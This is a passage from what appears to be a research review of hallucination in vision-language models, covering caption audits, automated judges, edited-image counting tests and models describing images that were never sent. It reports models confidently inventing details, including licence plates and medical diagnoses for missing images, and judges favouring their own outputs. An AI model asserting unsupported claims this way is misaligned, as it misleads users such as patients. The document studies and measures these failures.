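Wu, Chung and colleagues average this over questions or images, so a long answer counts no more than a short one.

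Relation errors affected between 20.6% and 25.3% of triplets in six open models. For LLaVA-1.5 the figure was 22.0%, compared with 18.6% for object errors, and Wu, Chung and colleagues conclude that relations are the more serious problem. A later paper, *Geo3R* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), gives Tri-HE's figures for the same model as 24.8% for relation errors and 12.4% for object errors, a much wider gap. Those numbers don't match Tri-HE's own results, so the narrower gap is the one to use.

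Even the narrower gap depends on the judge. Wu, Chung and colleagues switched to Llama 3.3 when they added newer models, because OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 they first used. With Llama as the judge, object errors outnumbered relation errors in all four models tested. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, had object errors in 26.2% of its triplets and relation errors in 11.8%. Both judges evaluated InternLM, whose relation error rate fell from 20.6% with GPT-4 to 12.5% with Llama. The finding that relation errors are more common therefore seems to reflect GPT-4's judgments as much as the models themselves.

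The paper's definition of a relation error also doesn't match its instructions to the judge. The paper defines a relation error as one that uses a relation found nowhere in the scene graph. "The dog is on the table" would instead be a "prediction error", because the cups are on the table and "on" is therefore in the graph. The judge's instructions don't include this distinction, so GPT-4 probably counted many such mistakes as relation errors.

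Because Tri-HE's questions ask for inferences, many of the errors are unsupported guesses rather than misperceptions. In one example, LLaVA's answer includes the claim that people are "walking around" a station, which the scene graph does not support. Tri-HE therefore provides better evidence about unsupported claims than about misperceived positions.

Models made fewer relation errors about the pairs of objects they mentioned most often. For LLaVA-1.5, the error rate was 18.4% on the most frequently mentioned fifth of pairs, compared with 22.0% overall. This is compatible with the R-Bench evidence that familiar combinations mislead models, because guessing the usual relation is right most of the time but wrong when a picture shows something unusual.

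### Human audits of stronger models

In two audits from 2026, people checked captions from much stronger models. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) collected about 104,000 sentences for *HalDec-Bench*, most of them from captions by ten models. Annotators marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown. The share marked incorrect was 6.5% for GPT-5, 7.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.2% for GPT-4o, 19.1% for LLaVA-NeXT and 26.6% for ShareGPT's captioning model from 2023.

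GPT-5 wrote about four and a half checkable sentences per image. If its errors were independent, roughly a quarter of its descriptions would contain at least one error. Some of the prompts had told the models to include only what was clearly visible. Saito and colleagues found that about 3% of the labels in a sample were wrong, nearly half of GPT-5's error rate, so the estimates for the best models are somewhat uncertain.

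Attribute errors were the most common kind for many of the models, but this category includes actions as well as colour and size. Position errors are split across three categories (location, direction and relation), which makes each category look smaller.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a different ranking. They had Gemini 3 Pro describe 1,000 images in an average of about 200 words each and paid annotators to correct every factual mistake. Errors about spatial relations were the most common overall, but the results varied greatly by type of image. The third column below is calculated from the paper's error counts and average caption lengths.

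| Images | Captions with an error | Errors per 1,000 words | Most common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 26% | 2.3 | colour and type of object |
| Charts | 41% | 4.9 | misread text |
| Screenshots | 68% | 7.0 | misread text |
| Film frames | 88% | 14.3 | spatial relations |
| Film posters | 90% | 11.2 | spatial relations |

Film frames and posters account for 69% of errors, so they largely determine the overall ranking. In natural scenes alone, the errors are mostly about colour and object type, which is closer to what Saito and colleagues found. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also chose images that were likely to cause errors, so these error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

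### Claims that might be true

*HalDec-Bench* gives each sentence one of three labels, and Saito and colleagues left sentences labelled "unknown" out of the error rates. Annotators chose this label when an object was too small to recognise or when a sentence described something invisible, such as a smell. The earlier claim about coffee in the kitchen cups would therefore not count towards a model's score. This is a problem for measuring honesty, because a confident claim about something the image can't show is one of the clearest examples of asserting more than one perceives.

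Other audits are stricter. The instructions in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) tell annotators to mark "teacher" in "The man is a teacher" unless the image makes it very clear, for instance by showing him in front of a class. Under Tri-HE's guidelines, human raters also count a true statement as a hallucination if nobody could infer it from the picture. The coffee would be an error under both rules. An audit of overclaiming needs such a rule, or at least a separate count of the claims that nobody could check.

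### When a model denies its own caption

A model will sometimes include a detail in a long caption and then deny it when asked directly. In an example from *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA-1.5 described a living room as having a potted plant on the floor, but correctly answered "no" when asked whether there was a potted plant in the image.

To find out how often this happens, they extracted claims from captions, turned them into yes/no questions, and put the questions to the model that had written the captions. They then checked 100 of the answers by hand for each of two models. For LLaVA-1.5, the answers were right this often:

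| Question about | "No" was right | "Yes" was right |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of an object | 94% | 97% |
| Attribute | 80% | 82% |
| Relation | 77% | 74% |

If the 100 questions were spread evenly, each percentage would be based on only about 17 answers. The gap between objects and the other two kinds may be real, but the difference between 80% and 77% is meaningless with so few answers.

In a larger check, *GLSIM* (Park and Li, 2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 about the objects in its own captions of MSCOCO photographs and compared the answers with the dataset's labels. Its "no" answers were right 70.8% of the time, well below the 94% that Han and colleagues found. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a program that matches words against 80 object categories makes mistakes that a person would not.

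Park and Li's scores also imply that the model denied only about 25% of the objects it had invented and confirmed the rest. The larger, 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 denied about 16%. A "no" is a useful warning, but this method misses most errors because the model usually confirms its inventions when asked. This agrees with Li and colleagues' earlier finding that InstructBLIP confirmed every object it had mentioned.

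The contradictions could be examples of a model going against evidence it has. About 24% of the objects in Park and Li's test were invented, so a "no" given at random would have been right about 24% of the time. The model's "no" answers were right 70.8% of the time, so it was clearly using information from the image. It had the same information when it wrote the caption, because the image was the same.

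A counterargument is that asking the question may produce the evidence. "Is there a potted plant?" directs the model to check the image for one, which it may never have done while describing a living room. The words already in the caption also make the model more likely to mention a plant, and a separate question is asked without those words. If so, the caption was a guess, and the model assessed whether there was a plant only when asked. A third possibility is that the model has no settled view.

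Asking the question again in several neutral wordings, or with the caption still in view, would help to separate these explanations. If the model denied every time that there was a plant, it would have a stable view that its caption contradicts. If its answers varied, it would have no belief under MASK's rule. Han and colleagues did not run these tests, because they wanted a signal for retraining the model rather than a diagnosis.

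Their result fits the negligence standard of Evans and colleagues better than a charge of lying. For some of these errors, the model could feasibly have recognised that its statement was probably false by checking it with one short question. That check would not have helped with the 75% of invented objects that LLaVA-1.5 confirmed.

### How far to trust automated judges

Checking captions by hand is slow, so most audits use a model as the judge. Saito and colleagues tested how well this works by asking models to rate the correctness of sentences from 0 to 100. They measured AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a correct sentence above an incorrect one, which is 50% for guessing. Gemini 3 Pro did best, averaging 79.8%, followed by GPT-5 at 77.9%.

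Judges did much worse on captions by strong models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.2% on sentences from ShareGPT's captioner but 54.2% on its own, barely better than guessing. This is partly because Gemini's mistakes are subtle (GPT-5 scored only 60.4% on them) and partly because models tend to favour their own writing. GPT-4o, for example, rated its own incorrect sentences higher than Llama 4's.

The judges also shared the captioners' prior knowledge. Saito and colleagues paired sentences with randomly chosen images, which gave little information about whether the sentences were correct, and Llama 4 assigned higher probabilities to the incorrect sentences than to the correct ones. Many false details appear in captions because they are what one would expect, and a judge with the same expectations is less likely to flag them. Averaging the ratings of two judges usually improved the results by a few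 points, but by at most 1.7 points on Gemini's captions.

Such weaknesses can distort comparisons between types of error. The judges were worst at spotting wrong numbers and wrong directions, such as a caption that says a person facing left is facing right. An automated audit is therefore likely to underreport counting errors and some spatial errors, and could make a model that is bad at these tasks look better than it is.

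Tests with planted errors overstate how well judges detect real ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked models to mark the wrong words in Gemini's captions, then repeated the test on corrected captions into which another model had inserted mistakes. They had already removed any inserted mistake that GPT-5.2 could spot without seeing the image. Even so, GPT-5.4's F1 score was 0.45 on the planted errors and 0.07 on the real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 and 0.12. Marking the exact words is hard, but both tests required it, so it doesn't explain the gap. The models ranked in much the same order on both tests, so planted errors are useful for choosing a judge, though not for estimating how much it will miss.

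Tri-HE avoids some of these problems because its judge reads a scene graph instead of the image. The judge can't misperceive the picture, but it can wrongly reject a true claim that the graph leaves out. Wu, Chung and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human ratings of answers about 20 images. The correlations ranged from 0.43 for MiniGPT-4 to 0.81 for LLaVA, and were higher with triplets than with sentences for every model. But people rated each answer as a whole on a five-point scale, so the comparison doesn't test whether GPT-4 correctly distinguished relation errors from object errors.

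The shortage of trustworthy labels also affects which errors researchers study. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers only object errors in captions, partly because these have the clearest labels. Park and Li extended their work to attributes and relations, but relied on GPT-4o to label the errors.

### Longer captions and silence

Whether a longer description counts against a model depends on the measure. Han and colleagues report that, in free descriptions on AMBER, GPT-4V invented a smaller share of the objects it mentioned than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did (4.6% compared with 6.3%), but a larger share of its descriptions contained at least one error (30.7% compared with 26.6%). This is probably because GPT-4V mentioned more objects per description.

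Some scoring rules have the opposite effect because they limit how many errors count against a long answer. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), a judging prompt for answers that involve complex reasoning limits the judge to flagging three sentences, so an answer with six faulty sentences would look no worse than one with three.

A very short caption can get a perfect score if only errors are counted. For a photo of a dog in a kitchen, "There is a dog" contains no errors but tells a blind user almost nothing about the kitchen. *PLANE* (2026) tries to address this with a benchmark called GIFT, for which people described 206 images in as much detail as they could, writing 2,120 triplets in total. A program extracts the triplets from a model's caption, and a specially trained judge compares them with the human list. The model gets one score for its false triplets and another for how much of the human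 list it covered.

Coverage scores discourage empty captions, but they treat every omission alike. If one of the kitchen cups stood in deep shadow, a model that left out its colour because the shadow hid it would lose as much as one that overlooked the colour in plain light. *CaptionQA* (2025) comes closer to giving credit for restraint, with a category for likely but absent objects that the caption "appropriately omitted". That category doesn't cover things that are in the picture but hard to see.

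Saying openly that a detail is unclear doesn't improve a model's score either. Tri-HE instructs GPT-4 to skip uninformative sentences when extracting triplets, and a worked example drops a statement that a question is hard to answer without more information. "I can't tell what colour the last cup is" would probably produce no triplet and so not affect the score. The judge does make some allowance for words such as "might" and "could be", so a model can benefit from hedging a guess.

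## Experiments that change the image

Several research groups have tested grounding by changing the image and checking whether the answer changes to match. Most use counterfactual images, which are edited so that the true answer differs from the expected one. An example is a photograph of a banana recoloured blue.

### How a paired test works

An experimenter can show a model a photograph of a dog standing on four legs and a copy with a fifth leg added but the same pose, background and lighting. For each image, the experimenter asks, "How many legs does this dog have?"

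| Ordinary picture | Edited picture | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Five | The answer follows the image |
| Four | Four | The answer follows the expectation |
| Four | Three or six | The model miscounts |
| Three | Any number | The model fails even on ordinary pictures |

The ordinary picture is a control. Without it, a wrong answer about the five-legged dog might only mean that the model can't count legs. CDH-Bench, the set of paired pictures from Chen and colleagues, turns the comparison into two numbers:

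drop = accuracy on ordinary images − accuracy on edited images

expected share = errors that give the expected answer ÷ all errors on edited images

For example, a model that answers correctly on 90 of 100 ordinary pictures and 60 of 100 edited ones has a drop of 30 points. If 30 of its 40 errors on the edited pictures give the expected answer, its expected share is 75%. When a question offers the right answer, the expected answer and two others, a model whose errors were spread evenly over the three wrong answers would have an expected share of 33%.

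### Counting unusual numbers of parts

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to counting. An image generator drew an ordinary picture and then changed how many of one feature it showed, such as a parrot's legs from two to four or a car's wheels from four to six. People checked every pair, and the generator redid the ones that failed. This produced 554 pairs covering 379 subjects, from mammals to flags and logos. Most of the numbers are small, because models miscount large groups even when nothing about the picture is unusual. The main test is multiple choice, and the four options always include the number shown and the usual number.

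They tested 16 models. The newest, all from 2026, were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma-4 family. They switched off thinking modes for the main comparison, so its scores measure quick answers.

The models' mean accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number made up 77% of their errors (the expected share). Accuracy was about the same (90.9% and 46.8%) when the models had to write the number instead of choosing it from a list, so the list didn't cause the errors.

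A high score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict a high score on edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited pictures right, fewer than the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, except in Gemma-3.

The comparison with people slightly favors the people. Each human answer is the majority vote of 25 participants who had passed a screening test, and six of the ten pictures in that test were edited, so they knew that unusual numbers might come up. The models had no such preparation. These differences might explain a few points of the 48-point gap on edited pictures, but hardly most of it.

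Accuracy on edited pictures was 69% when there were two parts to count and fell to 20% when there were seven or more. On ordinary pictures it stayed between 76% and 100%, with no downward trend. If the models were counting, larger numbers should have been harder in both kinds of picture. Many of their correct answers about an ordinary spider's eight legs, for example, must therefore come from knowing about spiders.

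The strength of the expectation matters too. Models gave the usual number for 73% of the edited pictures of insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of the edited pictures of houses and other buildings. This makes sense because insects have six legs, while a cottage can have any number of chimneys. The crawling creatures are probably also harder because they have many legs to count.

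The models gave the usual number far more often when a part was removed (64% to 67% of the time) than when one was added (22% to 36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. Another possible explanation is that a dog with three visible legs normally has a fourth out of view, so "four" can be a sensible answer. But people scored 97.5% overall, which suggests that they rarely read the pictures this way.

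Replacing "this parrot" with "this animal" in the question made almost no difference. Recognising the parrot in the picture seems to be enough to bring up the usual number. Alzahrani and colleagues then tried three ways of weakening that effect:

| Change | Models | Accuracy on edited pictures | Answers giving the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
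| Warning that some images have been altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Thinking mode | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |

Each recovers about a tenth of the 42-point drop. The thinking-mode result is the least certain because it comes from a single run of two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma-4 models.

The gains are small, but accuracy rose by nearly as much as the usual answers fell. A model that simply avoided the usual number and guessed among the other three options would be right only a third of the time. The warning adds no visual information, so where it led to a correct answer, the model must already have had usable information about the true number. Alzahrani and colleagues' measurements of attention, the weights with which a model draws on each part of its input, support the same conclusion.

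### An earlier test with lower scores

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, had already found a much larger failure. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on seven tasks. They first checked the models on 66 unmodified pictures, and all five answered every question correctly. On the main test, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched what would be expected instead of what the image showed.

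| Task | Example of a change | Mean accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | A puma with a fifth leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | A Sudoku grid with an extra row | 2.3% |
| Logos | An Adidas logo with a fourth stripe | 6.1% |
| Flags | A flag with one star missing | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that really do differ in size | 23.7% |
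| Chess pieces | A starting position with one piece missing | 26.3% |

The 17.05% average slightly overstates performance on edited pictures because it includes a 50.9% score for optical illusions, some of which were unmodified. When that score covers only modified illusions, the average is about 13%.

These scores are much lower than those in *CounterCount*, probably for several reasons. The models are older. Many of the numbers are large, since a Go board has 19 lines each way and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces. Most of the changes add or remove a single element, whereas *CounterCount* includes a giraffe with five heads. People with limited viewing time scored between about 45% and 96%, so parts of the test are hard at a glance. That difficulty doesn't explain the models' errors on animal legs, which people counted almost perfectly after two seconds. The models got 2.1% of those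 right, and in 94% of their mistakes they gave the animal's usual number.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on the original pictures and 25% on the edited ones. This is weaker evidence than the counting results, because the right answer changes from yes to no, and a model with a strong yes-bias would show the same pattern even if it had learned nothing about pumas.

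In *CounterCount*, removing the background had a much larger effect than blurring did. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers giving the usual number fell from 76% to 35%. Only about half of that drop came from a shift to correct answers, and other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. Some of the original failure must therefore be difficulty with counting, unless removing the background made the pictures harder to read.

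Other kinds of help did little. Asking the models to double-check their answers barely changed the results, and showing them examples of five-legged animals did not help. With tools for cropping and zooming, o4-mini's accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%, partly because it used them for just 30% of the questions. Accuracy rose with the length of the models' reasoning to about 40%, then fell. But models may reason longest about the hardest questions, so the fall doesn't prove that extra reasoning lowers accuracy.

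### Changed attributes and relations

CDH-Bench makes it possible to compare kinds of error, because it has 100 pairs each for counting, attributes and relations. Examples include a hand with six fingers, a blue banana and mice hunting a cat. These are averages over its eight models, calculated from the scores that Chen and colleagues give for each model:

| | Yes/no: ordinary → edited | Drop | Multiple choice: ordinary → edited | Drop | Expected share |
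|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 86% → 72% | 14 points | 94% → 65% | 29 points | 88% |
| Relations | 95% → 75% | 20 points | 95% → 74% | 22 points | 76% |
| Counting | 94% → 79% | 15 points | 88% → 62% | 26 points | 63% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that counting is the most persistent problem. It does have the lowest accuracy on edited pictures in the multiple-choice test, but accuracy drops most for attributes in that test and for relations on yes/no questions. The last column shows a clearer difference in the multiple-choice test. When models got an attribute wrong, they nearly always chose the usual one, while more than a third of their counting errors were some other number. Some counting errors therefore seem to come from following the expectation and others from miscounting.

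The attribute results call for some caution because the category includes density and temperature. One question is whether a piece of foam is light and airy or dense and heavy. A picture can suggest the answer but can't show it as directly as it shows a colour.

The models differed widely on the edited pictures. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82% and GPT-5.4 scored 59%. On yes/no questions, Gemini scored slightly higher on edited pictures (90%) than on ordinary ones (88%). Chen and colleagues suggest that it may simply answer "no" more readily, which would help because "no" is always correct for the edited pictures. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini also had the smallest drop in the multiple-choice test, at seven points.

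Within the Qwen3-VL family, both size and reasoning helped. Accuracy on edited pictures, averaged over the two formats, rose from 36% for the smallest ordinary version to 51% for the largest. The versions trained to reason before answering scored 53% and 58% at the same two sizes. Reasoning added 17 points for the smallest model, much more than thinking mode added in *CounterCount*.

In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) edited an attribute in each of a set of real photographs, for example giving a squirrel spiky quills instead of soft grey fur. This part of their benchmark has 639 images and 7,668 questions. None of the 13 open models they tested scored much above 60%. On average the models got 67% of yes/no questions and 65% of multiple-choice questions right, but only 19% of questions they had to answer in their own words.

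The wording of the question mattered about as much as its format:

| Wording | Example | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| States the usual fact first | "Normally a squirrel's fur is soft and grey. What is this one's like?" | 78.1% |
| Direct | "Is the squirrel's fur soft and grey?" | 67.7% |
| Assumes the usual fact | "Where is the squirrel with soft, grey fur?" | 51.1% |
| Offers two wrong answers | "Is the fur soft and grey, or liquid?" | 22.5% |

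Zhou and colleagues meant the first wording to mislead, but it produced the best results, perhaps because mentioning what is normal hints that something isn't. The last tests whether a model will reject both answers on offer, so a low score there doesn't necessarily mean that the model saw ordinary fur. The main results also omit scores for the unedited photographs. Without that control, they show that models handle these questions badly, but not how much expectations contribute to the errors.

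A model can correctly identify an object's unexpected colour in a picture as well as the colour it usually has. *Pixels versus Priors* (2025) introduced a collection of 469 recoloured objects, including a blue strawberry and an orange elephant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses it to ask models two questions about the same picture, such as what colour the strawberry is here and what colour strawberries usually are. The analysis covers only pictures for which a model answered both correctly, so it confirms that this is possible but gives no error rate.

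### Turning the image

Some changes to an image should leave the answer as it was. If a boy is eating a sandwich, he is still eating it when the photograph lies on its side. Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Relations Break*, turned pictures by 90 degrees in each direction and repeated 3,466 of the yes/no questions about relations from R-Bench:

| Model | Upright | 90° clockwise | 90° anticlockwise |
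|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 81.16% | 77.29% | 77.44% |
| LLaVA-Next 8B | 80.29% | 78.85% | 78.56% |
| InternVL2 8B | 79.80% | 75.36% | 75.62% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 78.02% | 72.07% | 72.65% |
| DeepSeek-Janus 7B | 64.66% | 64.66% | 64.66% |

DeepSeek-Janus scored 64.66% all three times, which is suspicious and is no evidence that it copes well with rotation. With this many questions, one extra mistake would change the second decimal place, so the model must have got exactly the same number right each time. It would do that if it always gave the same answer and that answer was right for 64.66% of the questions. This is only the most likely explanation, because Shin and colleagues don't report how often each model said yes. A fault that reused the same outputs would also produce identical scores.

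The larger drops in the study are harder to interpret. On MMRel questions, GPT-5.1 fell from 89.8% to 58.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 90.9% to 53.3%. Shin and colleagues kept the original labels after rotating the pictures, reasoning that people mentally turn a picture upright. But if a dog is to the left of a cat and the picture is turned clockwise so that the dog is above the cat, "the dog is to the left of the cat" and "the cat is to the left of the dog" are both false of the turned picture. A model that called both false would get only one right under the original labels, and a score of 50% is not far from what GPT-5.1 and Gemini got. This explanation alone can't account for Claude Sonnet 4.5's fall from 64.0% to 30.5% unless the selection contained many more true statements than false ones.

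Telling GPT-5.1 that the picture was on its side hardly helped. Automatically rotating the picture upright brought the model's scores on Reefknot's multiple-choice questions to within half a point of its scores on upright pictures, for both positions and actions. In practice, a simple program can fix this problem before the model receives the image.

Shin and colleagues also blurred the pictures, added noise, reduced the detail or changed the colour intensity. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.1 lost 9 to 12 points on positions and about 3 on actions, but on yes/no questions it lost more on actions than on positions. The results therefore don't consistently show that its answers about actions depend less on the image than its answers about positions.

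### Correct answers that survive when the object is gone

In *Behind the Magic, MERLIM* (2023), Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues removed objects from real photographs and filled the gaps to match the surroundings. One photograph shows a tennis racquet near a child's leg. InstructBLIP correctly listed the racquet, but listed it again after it had been removed. The first answer was accurate but not grounded in the image, and it would have passed a test that used only the original photograph. Villa and colleagues call such answers "hidden hallucinations".

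The models in this study are old, but the method showed that the best ones owed part of their apparent advantage to correctly guessing what was likely to be in the scene. When an edit removed the only object of its kind, the five models with the most accurate lists lost about eight percentage points of precision on average.

Villa and colleagues also asked about relations, such as whether the child has a tennis racquet, and added a negated version of each question. In the edited photographs, the right answer is "no" to the plain question and "yes" to the negated one. The table gives accuracy on the more plausible of their two question sets.

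| Model | Plain, original photo | Plain, edited photo | Negated, edited photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 46% | 4% | 94% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 62% | 25% | 80% |
| InstructBLIP (FlanT5) | 70% | 57% | 71% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 81% | 77% | 5% |

Qwen-VL-Chat said no most of the time, whatever the question, and Kosmos-2 said yes to almost everything. The negated questions exposed this tendency in Qwen-VL-Chat, which appears to be the best model on the plain questions alone and whose score hardly changes when the object disappears. The rotation study needed negated questions as a check on DeepSeek-Janus.

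### Synthetic images and traces of editing

Most of these pictures come from image generators, so something artificial about them might be causing the models' errors. In *CounterCount*, though, the same generator also made the ordinary pictures, and the models scored 91.6% on those. Vo and colleagues drew their flags, boards and grids with code, and the models failed on those too.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) mixed generated pictures with photographs from the web and real brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions, and nearly all of its errors were the expected answer. The test was a stress test because the prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking about the picture. The real photographs also still had to be altered with software. The result nonetheless makes it unlikely that the problem is confined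 to pictures generated from scratch.

Traces of the editing are harder to rule out. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes to photographs could lead models to report an object that wasn't there. For example, several models reported a knife when the stem of a banana was reshaped to resemble a knife's edge. The method searched for changes that fool a model, which ordinary editing does not do. Still, a leftover shadow could explain why a model goes on reporting an object after its removal. It is less clear how a stray trace would make models say that a dog with five clearly visible legs has four.

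### When the expected answer is the best guess

Five-legged dogs are rare, so a model that relies on its prior knowledge will usually be right. Suppose that one dog picture in 1,000 shows five legs and the rest show four, and that a model reads each kind correctly 95% of the time, mistaking four legs for five in 5% of the four-legged pictures. Out of 100,000 pictures, the model would read "five" correctly in 95 cases and wrongly in 4,995. A reading of "five" would then be right only about 2% of the time, and "four" would be the better answer.

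This is a fair reason not to treat the scores as error rates for everyday use. A model could be wrong on 50% of pictures chosen to defy expectations and still make very few errors on holiday photographs. Errors on unusual pictures matter more in work such as factory inspection or medical imaging, where people are looking for the unusual case.

However, this argument doesn't fully defend the models. Someone who has just learned that the pictures may have been altered should rely much less on what is usual, but in *CounterCount* the warning raised mean accuracy only to 53.8%. The argument also doesn't excuse answering "four" without qualification. A model whose reading conflicts with its expectation has a reason to mention the conflict, and the unqualified answer hides it from the user.

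### Poor perception or unused evidence

A high expected share shows that prior knowledge influences the answers. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that models mostly favour it over the visual evidence. The expected share alone can't establish this, because a model that saw the legs too poorly to count them would also do best to guess "four". An expected answer can come from a model that perceives wrongly, claims without enough evidence, or contradicts its own evidence.

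Low resolution doesn't seem to be the main cause. Vo and colleagues tested each picture at three sizes and found little difference, although enlarging a picture adds no new detail. Models did do worse on small features, getting 17.6% of the altered logos on shoes right but only 0.4% of those on cars, where the logo takes up less of the picture. Sun and colleagues supplied close-ups of the altered part. Claude Sonnet 4 gained nearly 12 points from them and GPT-5 between four and five, but most open models did no better or got worse. For counting, even the more helpful kind of close-up lowered average accuracy by three points.

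There is also some direct evidence that image encoders preserve the information. Vo and colleagues trained probes on the encoders' features, and these recovered the number of legs with 95% accuracy. They must have used open models for this, because the five in their main test are closed. Even with a good encoder, the language model may not receive the information or be able to use it.

In *ReactBench*, Zhou and colleagues had a language model sort the written reasoning behind wrong answers about edited attributes. In 50% of cases, the reasoning stated the usual fact with little sign of using the image. In 33%, it referred to the object but gave it its typical attribute. In 13%, it first mentioned the unusual attribute and then reverted to the normal one. For example, such reasoning might mention the squirrel's quills and then conclude that they must be fur.

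That last group is the closest these experiments come to showing a model contradicting its own evidence. But a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer, and a first mention of quills could be a passing guess. The larger groups are consistent with a model making a claim without enough evidence, but also with a model having the evidence and not writing it down.

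## Experiments that remove the image

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may have misread the picture. Removing the image rules out misreading. If somebody asks what colour the cups on a kitchen table are but forgets to attach the photograph, any specific colour, number or position in the reply is a claim without evidence. The model can still easily reply honestly by asking for the photograph or making clear that it is guessing.

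Researchers remove the evidence in three ways. Some send only the text of the question. Others attach a blank picture, or random noise, as Tong and colleagues do in one version of HumbleBench. Others attach an unrelated picture, which is a harder test because it contains real detail that the model has to recognize as irrelevant. This works only if the new picture lacks the thing in question. If the question is about the color of some cups, a photograph of a different kitchen might also show cups, and "green" might be a correct answer.

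### Describing pictures that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage" for a model describing, with no sign of doubt, an image that nobody supplied. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, which adds false details to an input that exists.

The Phantom-0 test has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include chest X-rays, birds, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. Each question refers to a picture ("Identify the bird species in this photograph"), but the message contains only text. GPT-5 judges whether each reply mentions a missing image or expresses any doubt. A reply that does neither counts as a mirage.

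The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time, on average across the categories. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd and read the number "BYR 3342" from a Texas licence plate. When asked about the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When asked to identify a celestial object, one model named Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon, each with suitable details such as rings or a reddish hue.

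Small changes to the prompt made mirages more common. Evaluators often tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. Without an image, the same instruction raised the mirage rate of most models to between 90% and 100%. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. The line had the same effect in consumer chat products, where models otherwise detected missing images more often than through the developers' interface. Because the line is false, mirages that result from trusting it are partly excusable.

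The judge probably counts too many replies as mirages. It checks whether a reply expresses doubt or mentions the missing image, but not whether it describes an image, so a reply that declined to give a diagnosis out of medical caution could still count as a mirage. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave the same instructions to a smaller judge and compared its verdicts with human labels. It caught 96% of the mirages, but only 48% of the replies it flagged were mirages. Their material included unrelated pictures, which a judge that reads only the reply cannot assess properly, so the error on Phantom-0 is probably smaller.

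Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of nonexistent medical image, repeating each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model diagnosed disease more often overall, including urgent conditions such as heart attack and melanoma. The request said that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which pressed the model to answer, so the results don't show how often it would invent a diagnosis unprompted. Invented diagnoses are still a serious risk for a patient whose photograph fails to upload.

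### How much accuracy survives without images

Many questions in image benchmarks have answers that a model can guess. To measure this, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score for each model on each benchmark:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without seeing any images. With images it scored 61.5%, so its mirage score, the ratio of the two accuracies, is 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or 71%. Asadi and colleagues report that, across four models and six benchmarks, models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average without images.

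They also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. The mirage scores below follow from those numbers. MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
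| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |

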